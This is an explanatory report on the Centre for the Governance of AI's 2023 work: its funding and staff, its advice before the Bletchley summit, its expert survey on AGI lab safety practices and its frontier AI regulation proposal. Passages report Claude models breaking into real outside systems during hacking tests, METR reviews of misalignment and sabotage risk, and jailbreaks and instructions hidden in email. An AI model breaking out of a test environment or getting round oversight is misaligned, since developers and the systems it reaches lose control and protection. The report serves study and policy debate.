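# The Centre for the Governance of AI in 2023: frontier AI regulation, lab practices, open-sourcing and the Bletchley summit

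## GovAI in 2023: its origins, its growth and its advice before Bletchley

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit research organisation with roots in Oxford that studies how governments and companies should handle advanced artificial intelligence. Its researchers also advise officials and companies, and it trains newcomers to the field and helps them into jobs at ministries, think tanks and AI companies. Demand for its research and advice, and for the people it trains, rose sharply in 2023. That year its researchers wrote or helped write a survey of experts on what AI companies should do, a proposal for regulating the most capable models, and a report on whether developers should let anyone download such models. They also advised the British government before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

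A few terms recur in all of this work. A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Frontier AI models are foundation models so capable that they could pose severe risks to public safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and an AGI lab is a company trying to build it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating point operations (FLOP).

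The year 2023 was unusually busy for people working on AI governance. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022. In the spring of 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a public statement suggesting that future systems could threaten human survival. By the end of the year, the United States had issued a long executive order on AI, the European Union was close to passing its AI Act, and Britain had held the first global summit on AI safety.

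### From a university group to an independent organisation

GovAI dates the start of its work to 2016. The centre itself dates from 2018, according to *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. It began inside Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded it and was its first director.

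In 2021 the group left the university. Dafoe became president, and Ben Garfinkel, who had been with GovAI for five years, became acting director. GovAI wrote in its review of that year that leaving gave it more freedom in hiring, fundraising and designing programmes, which it planned to use partly to close the gap between research and policy. It raised $3.8 million for the coming years. GovAI did not yet have its own legal entity. Its fiscal sponsor, the Centre for Effective Altruism (a charity later renamed Effective Ventures), took legal responsibility for the project and handled its money and administration.

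Garfinkel still led GovAI in 2023, by then as full director. His research had covered the security implications of AI, the causes of war and the difficulty of forecasting risks from technology.

### Growth, money and dependence

Most public information about GovAI in this period comes from its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), which is partly a fundraising document. The report put the team at 25 people in May 2024, but this included academics whom GovAI did not employ. Three of the eight core researchers had their main posts elsewhere: Robert Trager directed an AI governance initiative at Oxford University, Anton Korinek was a professor of economics at the University of Virginia, and Lennart Heim had just moved to RAND, an American think tank. Nine more of the 25 were research scholars on one-year visiting posts, and the other eight did no research. That left about five permanent research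 staff, including the director. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) counted only full-time staff in permanent and visiting positions, and reported about 20 at the start of 2024 and 30 at the end.

The training programmes grew faster than the core. In the seasonal fellowships, people new to the field spend three months in Oxford on a supervised research project. GovAI took 12 fellows in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 36 in 2024, one fewer than planned. Fellowship applications rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024. GovAI had also hosted 13 research scholars since the start of 2023. Former fellows found jobs at the UK AI Safety Institute, RAND, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and at the AI Now Institute, a research group more critical of the industry.

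It is harder to say how much the training itself helped these people. GovAI relies mainly on surveys of participants. In its first full survey of alumni, in 2024, the average respondent estimated that the fellowship had sped up their career by a year and raised their future impact by 50%. These are guesses by people who enjoyed the programme, and there is no comparison group. Once applicants outnumbered places by more than two hundred to one, those who got in would probably have done well without the fellowship.

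The publication count is also less solid than it looks. GovAI reported that its researchers had written or contributed to over 60 research outputs between January 2023 and March 2024. Its list has 37 papers and reports, 7 submissions to public bodies, 10 blog posts and 5 opinion articles, and two of the blog posts are round-ups of fellows' work. The *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) of GovAI's sponsor, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), gives about 53 publications, reports and working papers in 2023 alone, plus 35 shorter pieces. It doesn't list them, so the two counts can't be reconciled. It also puts citations of GovAI's research at just under 1,800 in 2023, up from under 1,350 the year before. By any of these measures, GovAI produced a lot of work for a group of its size, though outside co-authors did a good part of it.

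GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023, including $2.5 million on staff and contractors, $1.1 million on overheads, and $200,000 on travel and venues. Its spending rose to $6.07 million in 2024.

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker with close links to effective altruism, was GovAI's biggest funder throughout. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2023) records a $3 million grant for general support that Open Philanthropy recommended in May 2023, a figure that includes a revision made in July 2024. Good Ventures also records an earlier grant of about $2.5 million over two years. In spring 2024 GovAI expected a new commitment from Open Philanthropy that would cover most of its costs for the next two years. The other large donors in 2023 were the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation and an anonymous donor, while small donors gave just over $100,000 in total. GovAI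 acknowledged its dependence on Open Philanthropy and said it would hire a full-time fundraiser, which it was still planning to do a year later.

GovAI's sponsor, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), also relied on Open Philanthropy, which supplied £39 million of the £62 million the charity received in the year to June 2023. One of the charity's trustees worked for Open Philanthropy, as did Ajeya Cotra, a member of GovAI's advisory board. Open Philanthropy alone could have ended GovAI's growth by withdrawing its funding, but none of this shows that it steered GovAI's conclusions.

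One of Effective Ventures' funders, the foundation attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. The following month the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into Effective Ventures. In November 2023 the charity agreed to pay £3.3 million to the FTX estate. That month its trustees also decided to turn all of its sponsored projects into separate organisations and eventually close the charity. The trustees did not give the FTX affair as the reason, and GovAI described its coming separation as a way to build a global presence and deepen its partnerships. Both accounts may be true, but the decision covered every project in the charity, not only GovAI. The separation was completed in 2024.

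GovAI was linked to the AI companies more by people than by money. Anne le Roux, who had helped to set up the independent GovAI, left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president. Emma Bluemke, who had built up the fellowships from an unstructured cohort of four, also went to Anthropic. Dafoe remained GovAI's president while working at Google DeepMind. Two other members of the advisory board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Heim, who moved to RAND, had the kind of career that GovAI advertises. He had arrived as a fellow with little experience and within two years was a leading specialist on training compute and the chips used for it.

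These ties gave GovAI knowledge of how the labs work, which most officials lacked in 2023. But because GovAI advises on how to regulate these companies, the ties also make it reasonable to ask how far it would go in recommending something the labs strongly opposed. Dafoe and Cotra both stepped down when GovAI formed a proper board of directors in 2024.

### Memos, secondments and a private workshop

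In June 2023, the British government announced its plan for a summit but gave little detail. It said the meeting would consider the risks of AI, including those from frontier systems, and how countries could reduce them together. Outsiders then had a few months to try to fill in the agenda.

GovAI reports that its staff wrote memos for British officials and that it seconded people to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which ran the summit, to help with the practical work. It says it also held a private workshop of experts, published a post on what the summit should try to achieve, and offered remarks at the summit. Ben Clifford, a GovAI research scholar with a background in start-ups, worked with the government on both the summit and the AI Safety Institute. He later managed the international scientific report on AI safety that the summit had launched.

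There is no good reason to doubt that GovAI did these things, but it is less clear what they changed. The memos do not appear in GovAI's list of policy advice for the period and are not known to be public. Of the seven items on the list, six went to American bodies, and the seventh is a response to a British review of the country's computing resources. The sponsor's accounts include a statement that GovAI's researchers were able to "engage significantly" with the summit, but the sentence begins "Our Policy Team", so GovAI evidently supplied it. No known official account traces a decision at Bletchley to a GovAI memo.

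Personal connections probably mattered at least as much as written work. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy, had spent part of 2022 on secondment to the Cabinet Office. Jade Leung, who helped found and lead GovAI before moving to OpenAI, joined the leadership of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce shortly before the summit. She is now chief technology officer of the institute that grew out of the taskforce, and AI adviser to the prime minister, according to GovAI's *Team* page. This is influence of a kind, though it could equally be described as the same few dozen people moving between jobs in a small field.

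The workshop is the best evidence of what people around GovAI wanted from the summit, because its results are public and came out well before the summit took place. GovAI held it without government involvement and under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. In a July 2023 post, *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, Garfinkel and Heim sorted the participants' suggestions into six groups. They did not present the suggestions as a consensus or as GovAI's view.

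| What participants hoped for | What happened at or around the summit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statements by states, at the least one that made extreme risks a global priority | 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration | Largely met, in words |
| First steps towards new international institutions | States agreed to work through existing forums and backed a scientific report | Not met |
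| A showcase for British policy, including model evaluation and a planned licensing regime | Britain launched the AI Safety Institute and published 42 safety practices for developers, but offered no licensing regime | Partly met |
| Shared commitments by AI labs | Seven companies published their own safety policies | Partly met |
| Wider understanding of the risks | Government researchers prepared demonstrations of four kinds of risk | Likely, but nobody measured it |
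| Annual summits and further talks | South Korea and France agreed to host the next two | Met |

The summit satisfied several of the six groups of hopes, but these were so broad that almost any summit that did not collapse would have done so. Apart from the further summits, the participants' more specific hopes were less fully met. They had suggested that labs might promise to spend a minimum share of their resources on safety, and to pause development if a model produced certain results in tests for dangerous capabilities. The labs made no joint promise of either kind. The summit did not produce licensing either, which would require developers to get government permission before developing or deploying a model.

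In September Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, set out the government's objectives: a shared understanding of frontier risks, a process for international collaboration, measures for companies to take, joint work on safety research, and a display of the good that safe AI could do. These clearly overlap with the July post, but the overlap is little evidence that the post influenced officials, since several other groups published advice that summer and the goals are natural ones for a first meeting. The case for GovAI's influence would be much stronger if the government had adopted something peculiar to GovAI, such as the pause triggered by test results. The most defensible claim is that GovAI provided labour and expertise that a hurried ministry needed.

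### Whether to invite China

The workshop's one recorded dispute was about China. Several participants thought the summit might be the only real chance to bring the country into global rules for AI. The G7 and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, would exclude it by default, and the United Nations moved slowly. China's policy on advanced AI was still taking shape, and its government would be more likely to accept a framework it had helped write. Leaving China out would not remove the danger either. Garfinkel and Heim argued that export controls on chips would probably only delay China's ability to build high-risk models. Fynn Heide, a GovAI scholar who studied Chinese AI policy and agreed to be named, held that the summit could influence China for the better.

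One participant disagreed, arguing that China's presence could make the meeting less productive. The post also listed other possible drawbacks. Some states and private bodies might lose enthusiasm, and some subjects would be hard to discuss frankly with Chinese officials in the room. Smaller side meetings could reduce the problem but not remove it.

Britain did invite China. A Chinese vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, spoke at the summit, as did the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and both countries signed the declaration. The fear that other governments would lose interest therefore proved wrong, at least for this meeting. The worry about frankness is harder to settle. The declaration is mild, but declarations with 29 signatories usually are, and nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of the mildness was due to China. At about the same time, a group of Western and Chinese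 scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, issued a far stronger statement, though they did not have to bind any government. It called for mandatory registration of models above a certain level of capability, independent audits of developers, and a third of research budgets to go to safety.

### Two complaints and a friendly verdict

Before the summit began, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individual experts called it a missed opportunity in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They argued that it focused on remote dangers from frontier systems and excluded the workers and communities AI was already affecting, for example through automated decisions about jobs or benefits.

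The declaration partly addresses the critics' complaint. Its signatories named fairness, bias, privacy and accountability among the issues to address, called all of these critically important, and acknowledged risks in housing, employment and justice. One of the taskforce's four demonstrations was about harm to society. But the summit's practical results, the companies' safety policies and the scientific report, dealt chiefly with frontier models, and the declaration does little more than acknowledge everyday harms. The critics were largely right about this. Their complaint also applies to GovAI's workshop, which suggested, as a minimum, a statement about extreme risks. In the workshop's defence, a single summit cannot cover everything, and a short agenda may have made agreement between Washington and Beijing possible.

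People most worried about extreme risks had the opposite complaint, that the declaration was too weak. It mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, but not human extinction, which the heads of the AI companies had warned about in a statement they signed a few months earlier.

In *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues at GovAI called the Bletchley summit "largely a success" and its outcomes remarkable. One of the six authors, Ben Clifford, had worked on the summit, so the paper's reservations are more useful than its praise. It noted that the declaration said little about its goals or how later summits would pursue them. It called for companies to commit explicitly to following their published safety policies. It also treated the need for new international institutions as an open question and proposed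 a working group to study it. The main fear was that governments would begin to attend summits as a formality, each making less effort as it saw others do the same.

The summits have continued, in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, but their title no longer includes "safety". China signed the closing statement in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused to. GovAI has fared better. In November 2026 its team page listed 60 people, not counting affiliates and board members, and Garfinkel was still in charge.

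## The expert survey on what AGI labs should do

In the spring of 2023, each of the leading AGI labs had chosen its own safety measures, and no common standard existed. Seven GovAI researchers surveyed experts to learn which measures they already supported. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* that respondents, on average, agreed with all 50 practices listed in the survey.

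Schuett and colleagues had a simple model of how a company's practice becomes law. Companies try out different ways of managing risk, and some become accepted as best practice. Standards bodies draw on these when they write standards, and legislators then turn the standards into law. The researchers hoped mainly to help best practices emerge. Because the steps often overlap, they thought the results could also inform standards and legislation, including the EU's AI Act.

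### The respondents and the questions

The researchers invited 92 experts, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They selected people non-randomly, picking sectors first, then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally adding some individuals from elsewhere. They judged expertise by signs such as a person's publications and job. Of the respondents, 25 worked at AGI labs, which in this survey included Microsoft and Meta.

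Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic, while none gave OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta as an affiliation. At least five had close ties to GovAI or its main funder, Open Philanthropy. Two of the five, Dafoe and Trager, belonged to GovAI. *New Survey*, a summary by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues on GovAI's website, lists the other three (Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser and Carl Shulman) under Open Philanthropy.

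The survey had 50 statements about what AGI labs should do. Respondents had to answer 30 of them and could skip the other 20. Some statements described things labs already did or planned to do, and others came from published proposals and conversations with experts. Respondents rated each statement from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or answered "I don't know". The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement.

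### Near-unanimity, with a few exceptions

The mean rating across all the statements was 1.39, between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". For the average practice, 85.2% of respondents agreed and 4.6% disagreed. Seven practices won the agreement of 98%:

- assessing a model's risks before deployment
- dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm
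- third-party audits, in which someone independent of the developer examines the model
- red teaming, in which outsiders attack or misuse a model on purpose to find its faults
- safety restrictions on how people can use a model
- monitoring of deployed systems and their uses
- internal review of research for possible harms before publication

In this small survey, 98% agreement means that 50 of 51 people agreed. On dangerous capability evaluations, the one person who did not agree answered "I don't know" rather than disagreeing.

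Support was weakest for notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model (0.4), for not deploying models much more capable than any existing ones (0.6), and for letting researchers from other labs scrutinise models before deployment (0.7). All three statements were optional, and about a quarter of respondents skipped them. Notifying other labs was the only practice without majority support. Of the 38 people who responded to that statement, 16 agreed, 5 (13.2%) disagreed, 11 were neutral and 6 did not know. Few opposed it, and much of the weakness came from indifference or doubt. Schuett and colleagues suggested that some respondents may have thought notification impractical. One possible reason, raised by participants at a workshop they held during the survey, is that cooperation between competing labs could break antitrust law.

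### Lab staff and everyone else

Schuett and colleagues found that lab staff agreed with the practices most, with a mean agreement score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. They reported that the difference between lab staff and each of the other groups was statistically significant.

The evidence for this is poor. The researchers used a Mann-Whitney test, which compares every observation in one group with every observation in the other and counts how often the first is higher. With 25 people from labs and 13 from academia, there are only 325 such comparisons, but the published count is 325,295. The researchers must have treated each rating as a separate observation. Each person gave up to 50 ratings, though, and these are not independent, because a person may tend to agree with everything. Pooling them makes the sample look far larger than it is, so a difference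 due to a few people can easily appear significant.

The numbers have other problems. The published count for labs and civil society is 1,106,715, but 25 lab staff and 13 people from civil society rating all 50 statements would allow at most 812,500 comparisons. The paper's appendix gives each group's mean rating for every statement, and the overall gap between labs and academia disappears when these are averaged: the means are 1.42 for labs, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society. The appendix covers 11 academics rather than 13, but that cannot explain why the figure for lab staff is also lower than in the overall comparison, which includes the same 25 people. The claim that lab staff were the strongest supporters is best disregarded.

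Individual statements suggest a more interesting pattern, although none of the differences between sectors was significant.

| Practice | AGI labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission third-party model audits | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Pause training if a model proves dangerous enough | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Have an independent internal audit team | 1.12 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| Register large training runs with a government | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
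| Notify a government before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Let researchers from other labs scrutinise models | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Lab staff were less supportive than other respondents of telling governments what labs were doing and of pausing. They were more supportive of scrutiny by other labs, so their answers did not reflect a general dislike of being checked. Because the groups were small and the analysis corrected for 50 comparisons, only a very large difference could have been statistically significant. The differences may be due to chance, but the survey is not good evidence that the sectors agreed on these points.

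### How much the agreement means

In 2025 The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the paper. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both evaluators rated the paper highly, and disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

The main concerns in the anonymous *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) were that the sample may have had too many people who already cared about safety, and that agreement with an abstract statement is weak evidence of what someone would accept in practice. Respondents did not have to say whether they would still support red teaming or outside audits if these seriously delayed a product.

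The second evaluator pointed out that some statements came from the labs' own practices and plans, so lab staff unsurprisingly endorsed them. The evaluator also questioned the paper's conclusion that labs needed to improve their risk management. This objection is partly right, because a survey of opinions about what labs should do cannot show which practices they lack. But Schuett and colleagues had also looked for public information about the labs' risk management and found little.

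The researchers acknowledged several of these limits. They had probably favoured experts they knew, and people who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply. They did not ask why people agreed. They also did not say when a lab should adopt a practice, so one respondent could have read a statement as a demand for action now and another as advice for when AGI was close.

They defended the abstract wording, however, as "a feature, not a bug". They chose it intentionally, to find practices with broad support first and work out the details later, and accepted that it had probably raised agreement. This is a reasonable defence of the survey as a first list of candidates, but a weaker one of the survey as evidence for regulators, since disputes over regulation are usually about details such as cost, timing and who makes the decision.

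The researchers also applied this explanation unevenly. They suspected that abstract wording had generally raised agreement, but also that statements about specific ways of deploying models had scored lower because their wording was too general. Both explanations could be true, but nobody can check them without knowing the respondents' reasons. On the whole, the survey is good evidence that few people in this small field opposed the practices in principle, but poor evidence of how much they would have given up for them.

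### Third-party audits since the survey

By May 2023 OpenAI had announced plans for third-party audits, but Schuett and colleagues could find no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Outside review has since become much more common, though most of the detailed evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns Anthropic and comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks.

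METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the broadest exercise, a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the participating companies might act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Microsoft was the only one of the five companies named in the survey's definition of an AGI lab that did not.

The survey's statement was demanding because it called for audits *before* deployment. Several of the reviews came after deployment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed models that Anthropic had already deployed by the summer of 2025. (Karnofsky, a co-author, had answered the survey two years earlier.) Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which was published alongside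 the report. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, that model had been public for weeks.

A closer match is METR's (2026) outside evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its deployment, though the check was thin. METR worked without pay and had access to the model for ten business days. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

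*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was more critical. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had concluded. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

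Outside criticism also seems to have had some effect on what Anthropic publishes. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted, but readers cannot check how it reached those conclusions. Participants in GovAI's 2023 workshop had asked how outsiders could scrutinise models without revealing sensitive information, and three years later there was still no good answer.

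Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that these reviews are not a real check, because METR has too few staff, some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR discloses the social ties, and the point about authority is hard to rebut. But METR has published unwelcome findings, which would be odd if its reviews were only for show.

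Ajeya Cotra, a former member of GovAI's advisory board, doubts that the field is ready for audits. An auditor needs a clear claim to check and an accepted way to check it, and Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that neither exists yet for loss of control over AI. She argued that better evidence has to come first. If she is right, nobody yet knew how to do third-party audits well when the 50 experts endorsed them.

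### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Anthropic now runs dangerous capability evaluations on a large scale. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases from 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put them online. Anthropic's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 test transcripts but missed one of the four, which was discovered while Anthropic was preparing transcripts for METR.

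The survey asked separately whether labs should contain dangerous models, for example by cutting them off from the internet. Containment received less support (1.3) than the tests (1.9), although the safety of testing a dangerous capability depends on it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic, citing the incidents, had raised one of its risk estimates from "very low" to "low".

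It is also unclear what should follow from a worrying result, and a threshold is of limited use if informed people cannot agree on whether a model has crossed it. In 2023 one respondent suggested adding to the list that labs should track and report how far their models could automate AI research. Anthropic now does this. According to SiliconANGLE, the company thinks such automation may become a concern once the pace of progress has doubled, and in August 2026 it judged that this had not yet happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

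In the survey, 47 of 51 respondents agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Something similar has since happened. Cotra noted in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. They did so after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, rather than because a model had failed a planned test.

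### Risk management inside the labs

Schuett and colleagues saw a clear gap in the labs' internal governance because, judging by public information in 2023, no AGI lab seemed to have a chief risk officer, a board committee on risk or an internal audit team. Most respondents thought labs should have all three, with means between 1.3 and 1.4, but several answered "I don't know" about the first two. A more general statement, about company-wide frameworks for managing risk, drew 13 "I don't know" answers out of 51, which the researchers attributed to their own wording.

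Evidence on these practices is still scarce, but Anthropic has added internal checks. Two named reviewers wrote an internal review of its 2025 pilot report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on how the company governs such reports and how it reviews models before its own staff use them. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, a practice nobody proposed in 2023.

The survey's definition of an internal audit team is stricter: the team must be independent of senior management, report directly to the board and examine whether the company's risk management works. Even a good internal review of a single report does not meet that standard. There is even less evidence about the other labs, and labs have less reason to publicise how their boards handle risk than how their models perform in tests. It is therefore unknown whether the gap that Schuett and colleagues saw in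 2023 has closed.

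## The proposal for regulating frontier AI

The practices in the survey were voluntary. In July 2023, two months after the survey closed, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that self-regulation would probably not be enough for the most capable models, and that governments would have to make developers meet safety standards. The paper had 24 authors from GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities, think tanks and a law firm. Their contributions ranged from writing to taking part in a workshop on a draft. Being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim.

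### What counts as frontier AI

"Frontier AI Regulation" defines frontier AI as foundation models that could have capabilities that severely threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, causing catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, or evading human control. The definition excludes narrow models, such as one built only to find toxic molecules, because their makers intend or at least foresee the harm, so more targeted laws can deal with it.

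They wrote "could" rather than "does" because several of the proposed duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They did not think any mid-2023 model had such capabilities, but thought regulators should assume the next generation might.

The paper acknowledges a drawback to this wording. A regulator has to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before it can require the tests that would show whether it is. Some authors therefore preferred to define frontier AI by the developer's aim of producing new and broad capabilities. A regulator could recognise such work by, for example, its use of more training compute than any deployed model. This definition would be easier to apply, but it would also cover models that turned out to be harmless.

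### Why regulate before release

The case for regulation rests on three problems, one of which is the "unexpected capabilities problem". A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can improve abruptly, as researchers had seen with modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. New abilities can also appear after release, when users train a model further on their own data, connect it to tools such as a search engine, or find better ways to phrase their prompts.

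The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm. Users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's refusals, and attackers can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read. Developers often cannot tell good uses from bad, since a model can use the same ability to write a company newsletter or propaganda.

The proliferation problem arises because the most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to use, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. A model can spread when its developer releases it, a rival reproduces it or someone steals it. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

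Together, these problems weaken the simpler kinds of regulation. Rules for particular sectors, such as hospitals or power stations, do little about a criminal who discovers an ability nobody knew the model had. Rules that begin at release come too late if someone has already stolen the model, and later improvements are missed if the rules stop at release. The paper concluded that regulation had to cover development, release and the period afterwards.

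Some researchers called sudden jumps in capability a "mirage" produced by all-or-nothing scoring, since progress looks gradual when tests give partial credit. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often what matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and that nobody knows in advance which gradual measure will predict them. This is a good answer for a regulator, who needs to know whether a model can help make a weapon.

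Jeremy Howard, a founding researcher at the AI research group fast.ai, did not think these problems justified rules on development. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that a model is only a mathematical function and cannot hurt anyone until someone uses it. He therefore wanted governments to regulate uses, hold people liable for misuse, and require disclosure and safety checks when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

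The paper had already partly answered this objection by noting that developers use models internally, and thieves can steal them, well before release. Later events support this point. The Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during Anthropic's own tests. Howard could answer that a test is also a use, but a law that covered only products on the market would not have applied to those cases.

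### From standards to licences

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed three building blocks for regulation. One was a process for writing safety standards, which would move from company practice into law, as in the survey, but would involve academics and civil society from the start. Another was to give regulators visibility into what developers were doing, through disclosure rules, audits and protection for whistleblowers.

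The remaining block was compliance, for which the authors described increasingly strict options. Developers could certify themselves voluntarily. If that failed, a supervisory authority could publicly name companies that broke the rules, fine them or bar them from the market. The strictest option was to require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. A deployment licence would resemble the approval of a new drug. The authors compared a development licence to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States. They suggested that applicants for one might have to protect their models from theft and assess risks before a training run.

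The paper described licensing as warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches seemed inadequate. It cautioned that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could be excessive. In a summary on GovAI's website, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager listed whether licensing was "warranted and feasible right now" among the open questions. The paper clearly supported government preparation for licensing, but did not call for its immediate introduction.

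### What developers would have to do

"Frontier AI Regulation" suggested four initial standards. Developers should assess each model's risks, testing for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably people can control it. They should also let outside experts examine the model, follow set deployment rules based on the assessed risk, and monitor the model after release, repeating a lighter assessment about every three months. The paper's footnotes cited GovAI's survey as evidence of expert support for these practices.

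To show how assessed risk could decide deployment, they sketched four levels and gave an example from biology for each.

| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school and some high-school questions | Deploy without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person but has no new insights | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor closely, perhaps for 12 months |
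| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but, without safeguards, could predict which pathogens would escape them | Check who the users are, limit further training and block dangerous uses |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design new pathogens able to cause a pandemic like COVID-19, and order their manufacture by itself | Do not deploy, guard against theft and consider deleting the model |

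A capability counts as dangerous here only if harm is significantly more likely with the model than without it. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk.

The scheme is sensible, but only the examples at either end are easy to classify. Classifying the two in the middle requires judging what users might later get a model to do, and such judgements are as open to dispute as Anthropic's early warning threshold was in 2026.

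### A threshold that has to move

A regulator also needs to know which developers must do this testing. In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues suggested, without definitely recommending it, that the rules might cover any foundation model trained with more than, for example, 10^26 FLOP. That was probably more compute than had been used to train any model by then, and they estimated that the compute alone would cost close to $100 million or more.

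Such a threshold is simple and objective, and a developer can tell before training whether a planned model will exceed it. It also spares universities and small companies, because anyone who can spend $100 million on computing can probably afford to comply with the rules.

The main flaw of a fixed compute threshold is that training methods improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years a model as capable as one that once took 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^26 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss it. The authors suggested lowering the threshold by a formula tied to how well new models perform on standard tests.

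Lowering the threshold would fix that problem, but if the price of computing stayed the same, the rules would again cover small developers. A model at the lowered threshold would cost about $4 million to train, which many start-ups could raise. The paper acknowledged the broader difficulty that if millions of people could build such models, governments might do better to regulate their use and defend against harm.

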